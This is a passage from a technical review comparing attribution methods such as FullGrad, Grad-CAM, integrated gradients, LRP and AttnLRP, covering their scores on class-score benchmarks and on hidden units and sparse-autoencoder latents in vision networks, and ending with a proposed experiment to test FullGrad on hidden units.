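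Han and colleagues do not test this explanation, and ResNet50 also has batch normalisation and skip connections, which VGG16 lacks. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues found FullGrad and Grad-CAM about equally good on VGG16 when they removed the highest-scoring pixels. FullGrad's weakness on VGG16 may therefore be limited to tests of location.

The table also lacks a baseline that the location scores need, such as a map that always highlights the middle of the picture. On both networks, guided backpropagation beats saliency in the pointing game and in the share of relevance inside the mask, although its maps depend little on the class. A method can therefore do well on these photographs by highlighting the most conspicuous object, whatever the target class.

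### Why FullGrad's rank changes with the measure

FullGrad's attribution peaks on the object in 94 percent of the ResNet50 images, but less than 39 percent of its total attribution falls on the object. On VGG16, a smaller share of its attribution falls inside the object mask than for any other method. One likely reason is that FullGrad adds up thousands of non-negative maps, so even unimportant positions end up with a sizeable score.

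If an object covers 30 percent of an image, and a map has the value 1 on the object and 0.5 everywhere else, the share of the map's total inside the object mask is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46 percent. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel raises the share to 100 percent without changing the order of the pixels or the position of the peak. A low share can therefore come from a high background level rather than a wrong ranking. The background level still matters to someone viewing the heatmap, because it makes the whole image look highlighted.

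FullGrad has the highest fidelity of the existing methods that produce full-resolution maps, but all the fidelity scores are low. The best score in the whole comparison, 0.206, means the attributions account for only about 4 percent of the variation in the class score. The 200 blanked pixels make up 0.4 percent of the image and are scattered, so artefacts may cause much of the effect.

This may also be why integrated gradients and gradient times input have a fidelity of about zero. Their scores are both positive and negative, so they largely cancel when summed over 200 random pixels. If the class score falls mainly because dots land on the object, a smooth map without negative values predicts the fall better, even if it cannot distinguish one part of the object from another.

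Measured stability depends on how the maps are scaled. Han and colleagues divided each map by its maximum. If every value changes by 10 percent, a map with a typical value of 0.5 changes by 0.05 per pixel, while one with a typical value of 0.05 changes by 0.005. The measure therefore gives better scores to maps with low values almost everywhere. FullGrad's maps were the least sparse on both networks, which may partly explain its poor stability on ResNet50.

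SRD had the highest pointing-game and fidelity scores on both networks, but it includes a step that the other methods lack. At each position, SRD subtracts the average score over all classes and then discards negative results, which removes regions that support every class alike. Kim and colleagues report that without this step, the share in the mask for SRD's full-resolution version fell from 0.561 to 0.490 on VGG16 and from 0.576 to 0.507 on ResNet50. Other methods could use the same step, so part of SRD's lead is not due to how it divides vectors into shares.

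### Other activation functions

Han and colleagues also measured fidelity on CIFAR-100 with six versions of ResNet50, each with a different activation function. LeakyReLU multiplies negative sums by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, and the last four functions in the table are curved.

| Method | ReLU | LeakyReLU | ELU | Swish | GELU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.006 | −0.001 | 0.015 | −0.008 | −0.007 | 0.014 |
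| Guided backpropagation | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.005 | −0.004 | −0.014 | 0.042 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| FullGrad | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.209 | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| SRD | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.128 | 0.115 |

With the curved functions, FullGrad was clearly the best of the existing methods. This is surprising because the full-gradient formula needs no implicit biases for ReLU and LeakyReLU, but needs them for the other four. If completeness produced FullGrad's high fidelity, it should score at least as high with ReLU and LeakyReLU as with the others. Network accuracy, which ranges from 68.5 percent with tanh to 78.5 percent with LeakyReLU, does not explain the pattern either, since GELU and ReLU have similar accuracies but very different FullGrad scores.

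Grad-CAM's fidelity drops from 0.128 on the ImageNet photographs to 0.005 on CIFAR-100, with the same type of network and ReLU. Resolution is a likely cause, because CIFAR-100 images have only 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves very few positions in the last convolutional layer. Blanking 200 pixels would also remove about a fifth of such an image, so the test differs from the one on ImageNet.

### Classifying images from the biases alone

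Another experiment by Han and colleagues also suggests that the bias terms carry information about the class. They ran a network on a photograph and recorded which ReLUs were on and which values the max-pooling layers kept. They then replaced the photograph with zeros and ran the network again with the recorded pattern. VGG16 still classified 57.5 percent of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 69.8 percent normally. ResNet50 classified 56.9 percent correctly, compared with 74.4 percent normally.

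Han and colleagues present this result as evidence that inactive units matter, but it also measures the bias part of the full-gradient formula. The network is linear when the activation pattern is fixed, and gradient times input is zero when every pixel is zero, so the remaining output is the sum of all bias-gradients. In both networks, this sum alone is enough to identify the class for most images.

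Han and colleagues also filled the input with random noise instead of zeros, and VGG16 still classified 29 percent of the images correctly, when guessing would give 0.1 percent. So the pattern of active units holds much of the information.

This supports Srinivas and Fleuret's decision to count the biases, but it supports their heatmap less strongly. The network needs the sizes and signs of the bias-gradients to get the class right, and FullGrad removes both when it takes absolute values and rescales each channel. The experiment also doesn't show where in the image the information comes from.

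### Comparing methods at the same layer

Han and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for the top of the network with integrated gradients maps for the whole network. Rao and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their grid tests but did not include FullGrad. Their tests used VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method for each type of grid.

In the ordinary grid test, where the network sees all four photographs at once, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did badly when traced back to the pixels. They were almost as likely to place positive attribution outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer but badly at early layers. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's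 usual advantage therefore comes from the layer where it is applied, not from how it combines gradients with activations.

The advantage is still useful when someone only wants to know which object in a picture supports a class. A map from the last layer is then a sensible choice, whichever of these methods produces it. Such a map is coarse, though, since one cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard image.

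The ranking changed in DiFull, where the other photographs cannot affect the output. All four gradient-based methods were nearly perfect at every layer, as expected. Grad-CAM did worse than in the ordinary grid. When two photographs showed the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the output. This happened because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions. Layer-CAM, which does not average, did not have the problem.

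Differences between the two tests could explain why integrated gradients does poorly on the ordinary grid but scores 0.869 in the pointing game on VGG16. The pointing game uses only the highest pixel, and most of its photographs have one main object. The grid test uses all the positive attribution and includes three other objects that the network recognises with high confidence. A map that highlighted all four objects equally would score 0.25 on the grid, but might do very well in the pointing game on each photograph separately.

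### Smoothing and batch normalisation

Rao and colleagues suspected that noise was hiding useful information in the pixel-level maps, so they blurred the finished maps. On VGG11, integrated gradients blurred with a 257-pixel-wide filter located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids.

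Blurring works because positive and negative scores in the same area cancel. Suppose two pixels in the correct photograph have scores of +3 and −1, and two in another photograph have +2 and −3. Before blurring, the correct photograph has 60 percent of the positive attribution. If blurring merges each pair, the totals are +2 and −1, and the correct photograph has all of the positive attribution. Taking absolute values before blurring would give totals of 4 and 5, so the wrong photograph would have the larger share.

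The filter improved location but removed detail, since its standard deviation was about 64 pixels, more than a quarter of the width of one photograph. The result is therefore evidence that integrated gradients can find the right object, but not that individual bright pixels in its maps are meaningful.

Blurring helped gradient times input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the difference came from batch normalisation, which VGG11 lacks. Batch normalisation centres activations on zero, which makes their signs, and so the signs of their contributions, nearly arbitrary. The information about whether a feature counts for or against the class then moves into the batch normalisation biases. Rao and colleagues also tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, and blurring again brought no consistent improvement. This fits their explanation but does not establish how batch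 normalisation causes the effect.

If Rao and colleagues are right, gradient times input leaves out important information in networks with batch normalisation, and the full-gradients contain it. That information is in the signs, which the FullGrad heatmap discards. A signed version of FullGrad, blurred in the same way, would better test whether the biases help to locate the evidence for a class.

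### Maps for different classes

The loss of signs matters most when comparing maps for different classes. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) applied Grad-CAM and FullGrad to a two-class industrial task. In its examples, Grad-CAM highlighted different regions for the positive and negative classes, while FullGrad gave nearly the same map for both. The paper calls FullGrad class-agnostic and attributes this to the early layers, whose features do not yet separate the classes.

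There is a simpler explanation for a network with two classes. Training tends to push the two scores in opposite directions, because only their difference affects the predicted probability. Suppose the scores are 3·u and −3·u, with u from the small network. Their gradients, (6, 3, 3) and (−6, −3, −3), have the same absolute values, so FullGrad gives both classes the same map. Grad-CAM gives them different maps because it keeps only positive values.

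In this case, the same pixels matter to both scores and only the direction of their effect differs, so FullGrad does not ignore the target. But a user cannot learn why the network predicted "faulty" rather than "sound" by comparing the two maps.

With many classes, the scores are not simple opposites, and the evidence is more limited. Han and colleagues show maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog, and state that methods other than SRD gave nearly identical maps for the two classes. They judged this by eye, and it conflicts with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM clearly separates a cat from a dog. Differences in the layer and network used may explain some of the disagreement.

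### How other benchmarks compare

Integrated gradients beat gradient times input fairly consistently, in the pointing game on both networks and in tests by Kim, Lee and colleagues on photographs of pets. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.238 | 0.406 | 0.226 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.379 | 0.526 | 0.344 |
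| Blur IG | 0.546 | 0.625 | 0.525 |

Integrated gradients did better on both insertion and deletion for all three networks, so averaging gradients along a path seems worth the extra computation for class scores. Blur IG's larger lead suggests that the choice of path matters at least as much as the averaging.

It is less clear whether integrated gradients or SmoothGrad does better. In the pointing game, integrated gradients did slightly better on VGG16, but SmoothGrad did much better on ResNet50. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar lead for SmoothGrad, which scored 0.77 to 0.79 depending on settings, against 0.60 to 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for plain gradients. The share of attribution on the object differed much less, at about 0.55 for SmoothGrad, 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for plain gradients, and the error intervals of the last two overlapped.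 SmoothGrad thus seems better at placing its peak on the object than at keeping the rest of its map there.

A single method can also do better on one measure than on another. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) introduces a new method and compares it with others on photographs of birds and pets. Score-CAM, which weights each channel by its effect on the class score when the channel's map is used as a mask, overlapped best with the objects' outlines. But on deletion with the bird photographs, where lower is better, Score-CAM scored 0.426 and the new method scored 0.164. The paper argues from this that covering an object is different from finding the parts that determine the class.

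The argument is reasonable, but the numbers are weak evidence against Score-CAM in particular, because the best of the other existing methods scored 0.409. How well Score-CAM does on outlines also depends on the network. In Han and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest share inside the mask on VGG16, at 0.582, but on ResNet50 it scored 0.381, below Grad-CAM.

In medical imaging, users often want a heatmap to mark out a region such as a lesion. To compare the heatmap with an outline of the region, they usually keep only the pixels above some cut-off. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) examines how the cut-off affects the ranking of methods, including Grad-CAM and several versions of integrated gradients, on photographs of skin lesions. It finds that the cut-off matters for gradient-based methods but not for LIME, which gives one score to each patch of similar pixels.

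A small example shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose a lesion covers 30 of an image's 100 cells. Overlap is the number of kept cells on the lesion divided by the number of cells that are kept, on the lesion, or both.

| Map | Top 10 cells: on the lesion | Overlap | Top 30 cells: on the lesion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp map | 10 | 10/30 = 0.33 | 15 | 15/45 = 0.33 |
| Broad map | 8 | 8/32 = 0.25 | 24 | 24/36 = 0.67 |

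The sharp map scores higher at the stricter cut-off and the broad map at the looser one. Both results are valid because the sharp map is better for finding a point inside the lesion, while the broad map is better for showing its extent. A comparison at a single cut-off can favour one type of method, so researchers should report the overlap over a range of cut-offs.

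## Which methods find the relevant regions for a hidden unit?

Researchers have tested heatmaps for hidden units far less often than heatmaps for class scores. The most direct tests used the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a vision transformer. Attribution identified the relevant patches better than a latent's own activation map did. A transformer version of layer-wise relevance propagation performed best, followed closely by integrated gradients. The tests did not include FullGrad.

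### Active in one place, activated from another

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a token, a list of numbers that corresponds to the channels at one position in a convolutional network. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. After several layers, the token for a patch of floor may mostly hold information about an object on the other side of the image.

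Suppose an image has three patches, showing pills, a face and the floor. Only the pills patch contains the pattern that a latent detects, at a strength of 4. After an attention layer, the pills token holds half of that strength, the face token a quarter and the floor token three quarters. The latent subtracts 1 from each token's strength and applies a ReLU.

| Patch | Pattern in the patch | Token after attention | Activation of the latent | Gradient times input, for the latent at the floor token |
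|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The activation map is brightest on the floor, although the floor contains nothing that the latent responds to. Adding only the floor to a blank image leaves the latent off, while adding only the pills brings it back to 2 at the floor token if the attention weights stay the same. In a real transformer the weights would change, because the network computes them from the image.

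Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, call a latent "non-localized" if its strongest activations are scattered over the image. One example is a latent they label "Three", which activates most strongly on seemingly arbitrary patches. Attribution highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

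The problem is greatest for the class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information from the whole image. Its latents have no activation map, but one can still trace them back to the pixels. For a class-token latent labelled "Green Image", the attribution map covered green areas throughout the scene.

An attribution map cannot show how the highlighted regions combine to activate a hidden unit. Han and colleagues write that the latent "Despair" fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. Suppose the pills and the face each have a strength of 1. A latent that multiplies the two strengths and one that averages them would both have a value of 1, and integrated gradients from a blank image would give each region 0.5 in both cases. Removing the face shows that only the first latent needs both regions, because the product falls to 0 while the average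 falls only to 0.5.

In a convolutional network, a unit's theoretical receptive field limits how far the evidence can lie from the unit's position. Units in deep layers often have theoretical fields larger than the image, but their effective fields are smaller, so the evidence should usually lie closer to the unit's position than in a transformer.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target's value instead of the number 1 that starts a gradient. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule for passing this value, called relevance, back from a unit j to one of its inputs i:

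relevance passed to i = (contribution of i to the sum inside j / whole sum inside j) × relevance of j

An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each. In the small network, on the image (2, 1, 1), the rule works as follows if the biases count as inputs:

1. The sum inside u is 4 from h1, −0.5 from h2 and 1 from the bias. The relevance of u, 4.5, therefore divides into 4, −0.5 and 1.
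2. The sum inside h1 is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Its relevance of 4 divides in the same proportions, giving 4 to x1, 2 to x2 and −2 to the bias.
3. The sum inside h2 is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Its relevance of −0.5 divides into −1 for x2, +1 for x3 and −0.5 for the bias.
4. The pixels' totals are 4, 1 and 1.

In a ReLU network, the inputs' shares under the basic rule are the gradient-times-input map, and the biases' shares are the bias-gradients of the full-gradient formula, so the rule adds nothing new.

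LRP's map depends on the rule used. Many users want the whole 4.5 to reach the pixels, which means leaving the biases out of the sums. This fails for h2 because its pixel contributions, 1 and −1, sum to zero, and the rule would divide by that sum. One remedy is to count only positive contributions. All 4.5 then goes to h1, which passes 3 to x1 and 1.5 to x2. The resulting map, (3, 1.5, 0), adds up to the value of u, but it misses x3, as guided backpropagation did, even though brightening x3 raises u. When Kim and colleagues applied this version to class scores, the map's peak fell on the object in 86 percent of photographs with VGG16 but only 54 percent with ResNet50.

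### Passing relevance through attention

AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers. It mainly adds a rule for products, because an attention layer multiplies information from each token by an attention weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the information has a value of 4, the product is 2. LibraGrad, described earlier, assigns the whole 2 to the information.

AttnLRP gives 1 to each factor, then passes the attention weight's share back to the tokens that determined the weight. A patch that matters only because it directs attention to another patch can therefore receive relevance, which it cannot with LibraGrad. Both methods use the same correction for layer normalisation.

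The result is one score per channel for each patch, and these scores must be combined into one. Kim and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares. They also give an example in which the choice of rule changes the ranking. One source has channel scores of (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4). Plain sums are 0 and 0.8, so the second source ranks higher. The square-root rule gives 1.41 and 0.57, which reverses the order. It also removes the sign, so a patch that suppresses a latent can look as bright as one that activates it.

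Kim and colleagues use sharing ratio decomposition (SRD) to trace hidden activations in convolutional networks, and they also compared it with other methods on class scores. SRD produces one map for all the channels at a position, so it does not show which regions matter to a single channel. Suppose two channels have the values 3 and 4, and the first comes entirely from the left of the image and the second entirely from the right. SRD assigns 9/25 of the relevance to the left and 16/25 to the right. This is a reasonable map for the pair, but the first channel depends only on the left.

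### Insertion tests on SAE latents

Han and colleagues tested maps for latents in CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that learned to match pictures with captions. They trained an SAE for every layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet photographs. For each latent, they ranked the image's patches in five ways:

- by the latent's own activation on each patch
- by the plain gradient of the latent
- by integrated gradients
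- by KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the network on many partly masked images
- by AttnLRP

They then added the patches to a blank image in ranked order and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. AttnLRP gave the largest area under the curve. The attribution rankings beat the activation ranking across the layers, with a modest gain even for latents whose activation map already covered the right region.

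This is the best direct evidence on how to trace a hidden unit to an image, but it leaves the size of the differences unclear. Han and colleagues show the areas in a chart and describe their sample only as "a set of images and features". KernelSHAP's worse result is also hard to interpret. It should have an advantage because it uses masked images, as the test does. But this network divides a standard image into 256 patches, and KernelSHAP's estimate is noisy unless it uses a great many masked versions of the image.

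Insertion also measures only whether the top patches are enough to activate the latent. In the pills example, if the image had a second heap of pills, inserting either heap would restore the activation, but removing only one might change little. According to the paper's abstract, attribution is also better at suppressing activations, but the experiments described only insert patches. A deletion test would show whether the latent's activation depends on the highlighted patches.

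The test also measures contribution rather than sensitivity, so plain gradients may still find the patches a latent is sensitive to.

### How many latents are non-local?

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. They counted a latent as non-local if its most active patches did not match its attribution map. Such latents were rare before layer 9, where they all belonged to the class token. Their share then rose to a peak of about 14 percent in layer 22, near the top of the network.

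Even if these 100 latents were a random sample, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be from 9 to 22 percent. They may also not be typical, because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested sets of latents at once. The first latents in such an SAE usually belong to every set and tend to capture broad concepts, so the share could differ among later, more specific latents.

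The count also depends on accurate attribution maps, since a faulty map can make a well-localised latent look non-local. Han and colleagues acknowledge that judging by hand is subjective. The trend across layers is more convincing than the exact figure, because attention mixes more information with every layer. Even at the peak, the activation and attribution maps roughly agreed for about 86 percent of the latents inspected.

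### What the 2026 version changes

The same three researchers describe the insertion test again in the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, with the same network, type of SAE and amount of training data. It is best to count the two accounts as one experiment. The newer account is more cautious in several ways:

- Integrated gradients now follow AttnLRP "closely".
- Attribution "generally" beats the activation ranking, whereas the older paper reported a large lead.
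- The method's name changes from Causal Feature Explanation to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation.
- The insertion test becomes a "proxy" for whether the highlighted patches are sufficient.
- The 14 percent figure is gone, though the paper still says that non-local latents become more common in deeper layers.

The more cautious wording is justified. Adding a patch and measuring the latent shows the patch's causal effect, at least on the altered image. But a score in an AttnLRP map comes from rules for dividing relevance, and other rules would give other scores. It does not measure the effect of adding or removing anything. Kim and colleagues accordingly do not claim formal causal identification.

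Because the gap between the two best methods is small, the choice between them can depend on practical differences. Integrated gradients work for any differentiable target without layer-specific rules, but they require many backward passes and a baseline. AttnLRP needs only one pass, but it requires a suitable rule for every operation in the network. Integrated gradients are therefore easier to use for a few latents in an unfamiliar network.

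### Starting from the class score

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), introduced by Achtibat and colleagues, traces how a class score depends on the image through chosen hidden units. It runs LRP from the class score back to the layer with the chosen channel, sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. For example, with the class "dog" and a channel that detects fur, the map shows where fur supports "dog". Conductance, described earlier, does something similar with integrated gradients.

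A map that starts at the channel's own activation can look quite different. The earlier two-position channel has activations 2 on the left and 1 on the right for the image (2, 1, 1). Suppose a class score equals minus the left activation plus three times the right one, which makes it −2 + 3 = 1. With the basic LRP rule and the biases counted as inputs, the two maps are:

| Starting point | x1 | x2 | x3 | Biases | Sum |
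|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channel, summed over positions | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| The class score, through the channel | −2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

x1 helps to activate the channel, but it does so at a position where the channel counts against the class.

Achtibat and colleagues found such differences in VGG-16. Four channels in one layer all responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps were partly alike. On a picture of a remote control, two channels that detect round buttons received positive relevance for the correct class, while a channel for typical keyboard layouts received negative relevance. The fourth channel was active but received no relevance, so a CRP map would be the wrong tool for finding out what activated it. On a picture of a laptop, the signs for the round-button and keyboard channels were nearly reversed.

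*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks that take DNA sequences as input. A unit's activation reflects what it detects in the sequence, while its CRP relevance also depends on how later layers use it to predict a class. Because a unit can seem relevant by chance, the paper proposes testing groups of units on many inputs while limiting the probability of even one false discovery.

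*OPTIMUS-Prime* also makes maps through selected units. It looks for a minimal set of units in the last hidden layer whose present values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values between 0 and 1 the other units take. It then adds up the gradients of the selected units along the path of integrated gradients, each multiplied by the unit's weight in the class score. The guarantee does not extend to the highlighted pixels, because keeping only those pixels may change the units' values.

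Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people. They trained one classifier that relied on a thick black border around the image and another that did not. For each method, 25 participants with no special training judged from the explanations whether the border affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
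| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, yet they reported the highest confidence. The study shows that explanations through hidden units can be useful, but not that CRP locates pixels better, because only the CRP group also saw pictures in which the same channels had been important. The black border may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, since they give black pixels no relevance if the baseline is black.

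### Influence between hidden layers

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues measured how concepts in one layer of ResNet50 contribute to a concept in a later layer. They grouped similar activation vectors in each layer and used the centre of each group as a concept. The test then had four steps:

1. Rebuild the earlier layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few of its concepts.
2. Use an attribution method to score how much each of these concepts contributes to the chosen concept in the later layer.
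3. Delete the earlier concepts in order of their scores by setting their weights to zero, or insert them in the same order.
4. Run only the part of the network between the two layers, and measure how closely its output points in the direction of the later concept.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients gave a faster fall when concepts were deleted and a faster rise when they were inserted than gradient times input, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP. The insertion curve sometimes rose above its final value, which can happen when some concepts contribute negatively. If three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −1, inserting the first two gives 4, and adding the last lowers the total to 3.

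This result is compatible with AttnLRP's lead in the transformer, because it concerns a convolutional network, short stretches between hidden layers and a different version of LRP. It supports using integrated gradients for hidden targets, but it is not direct evidence of which pixels matter.

The test also sets concept weights to zero, which is where the path of integrated gradients starts. As with the removal of single units, this shared baseline can favour the method. The rebuilt activations are also only rough copies of the real ones. Reconstruction errors were between 37 and 69 percent of the activations' size in the layers for which Kim and colleagues report them. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how the network behaves on unfamiliar activations.

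### Changing the latent itself

Another way to study a latent is to change its value and observe how the network's output changes. Adding or removing image patches instead tests how the image affects the latent, and a latent can pass one of these tests but fail the other.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combines a heatmap with such changes. Flovik trained one SAE on the last layer of a ResNet-18, after averaging each channel over all positions, and another on the class token of a vision transformer. To show which parts of the image contribute to a latent's activation, he adapted Grad-CAM to take the latent as its target.

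Grad-CAM's formula suits a latent that is a weighted sum of the channels' averages, because the latent's gradient is then the same at every position of a channel. Averaging the gradient therefore loses no information, and the map before its final ReLU divides the weighted sum correctly among the positions. The map still cannot show which pixels activated each position.

Flovik then changed the weights of the final layer to weaken or strengthen a latent's influence. Weakening the main "church" latent reduced accuracy for churches to nearly zero and hardly affected other classes. Weakening a "tower" latent lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but not for churches, although pictures of both activated it. A heatmap of this latent could correctly highlight a church's tower even though the classifier can recognise the church without the latent.

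Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address a different limit of heatmaps. If one latent responds to the colour of some feathers and another to their pattern, even perfect heatmaps for the two would look alike. Gu and colleagues therefore strengthen or weaken a latent and use a decoder to turn the changed tokens back into a picture. The images that activated one latent most strongly all showed birds with conspicuous tails, and strengthening that latent made the tail whiter in the reconstructions.

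Such explanations were tested by asking a language model which of two new images would activate a latent more. For photographs of North American birds and the vision transformer DINOv3, accuracy was 66.3 percent with strongly activating examples alone, 73.0 percent when weakly activating examples were added, and 74.8 percent when the reconstructions were added as well. Adding the reconstructions to both kinds of examples improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by at most 1.8 points. The weakly activating examples thus contributed more than the reconstructions did.

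For latents of the class token, Gu and colleagues first use gradients to select patches. They keep the smallest set that accounts for at least 80 percent of the total gradient size. They compared two ways of changing these patches to strengthen the latent, on 128 latents with five images each:

- Moving the patches directly along the gradient worked only for very small changes. Larger ones ruined the reconstructed picture.
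- Moving them along a combination of patch latents that the gradient identified as influential worked over a much wider range.

The direct method's failure is consistent with the fact that a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes. Both methods changed the same patches, so the failure is not evidence against using the gradient to locate patches. However, the selection has a weakness that this comparison cannot test. Gu and colleagues trace the latent back only to the tokens of the second-to-last layer, which already contain information from all over the image. A selected token may therefore lie far from the pixels that matter, as with the floor and the pills.

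Changing a latent is also inexact. When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructed pictures back into the network, single patch latents had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases, compared with 87.0 percent for class-token latents. Errors may come from the SAE or the decoder, so a visible change in the picture may not correspond exactly to the latent.

### The missing test of FullGrad

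Kim and colleagues tested FullGrad on class scores, but not on latents or between layers. Han and colleagues also left it out, and the FullGrad and DeepMaps studies evaluated only the outputs of whole networks. These studies therefore don't show whether FullGrad works for hidden units, though a test may exist elsewhere.

An experiment with convolutional networks could answer the question:

1. Take VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, and ResNet-50. Choose 50 channels at each of five depths and 20 images that activate each channel. The target is the sum before the ReLU at the channel's most active position.
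2. Compute FullGrad on the part of the network beneath the target. Compare it with the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and the enlarged activation map.
3. Delete and insert pixels in the order of each map, but only within the unit's theoretical receptive field. Repeat the test with blurred pixels in place of blank ones, and always measure the target at the original position.
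4. Add two variants of FullGrad, one without the rescaling of each channel and one with activations in place of biases.

The variants are needed to test whether the biases help. In standard FullGrad, rescaling cancels the size of each bias, so good results would not be evidence that the biases help. If FullGrad works because it combines many layers, its lead over gradient times input should grow with the unit's depth.

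Two controls would help check whether a good result is misleading. One is a bell-shaped map centred on the unit's receptive field and the same for every image. Even this map should beat a random order, because pixels near the centre of the field usually have the most influence. The other is the FullGrad map of a different channel at the same position on the same image. It may look much the same as the original unit's map because of FullGrad's equal weights. If the other channel's map does just as well, FullGrad has found a conspicuous area within the receptive field, but not what activated this unit.

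FullGrad could be tested in a vision transformer on the same latents that Han and colleagues used. It would need LibraGrad's corrections there, and the methods to beat would be AttnLRP and integrated gradients. The test should include both deletion and insertion and report results separately for non-local latents, where the choice of method matters most.
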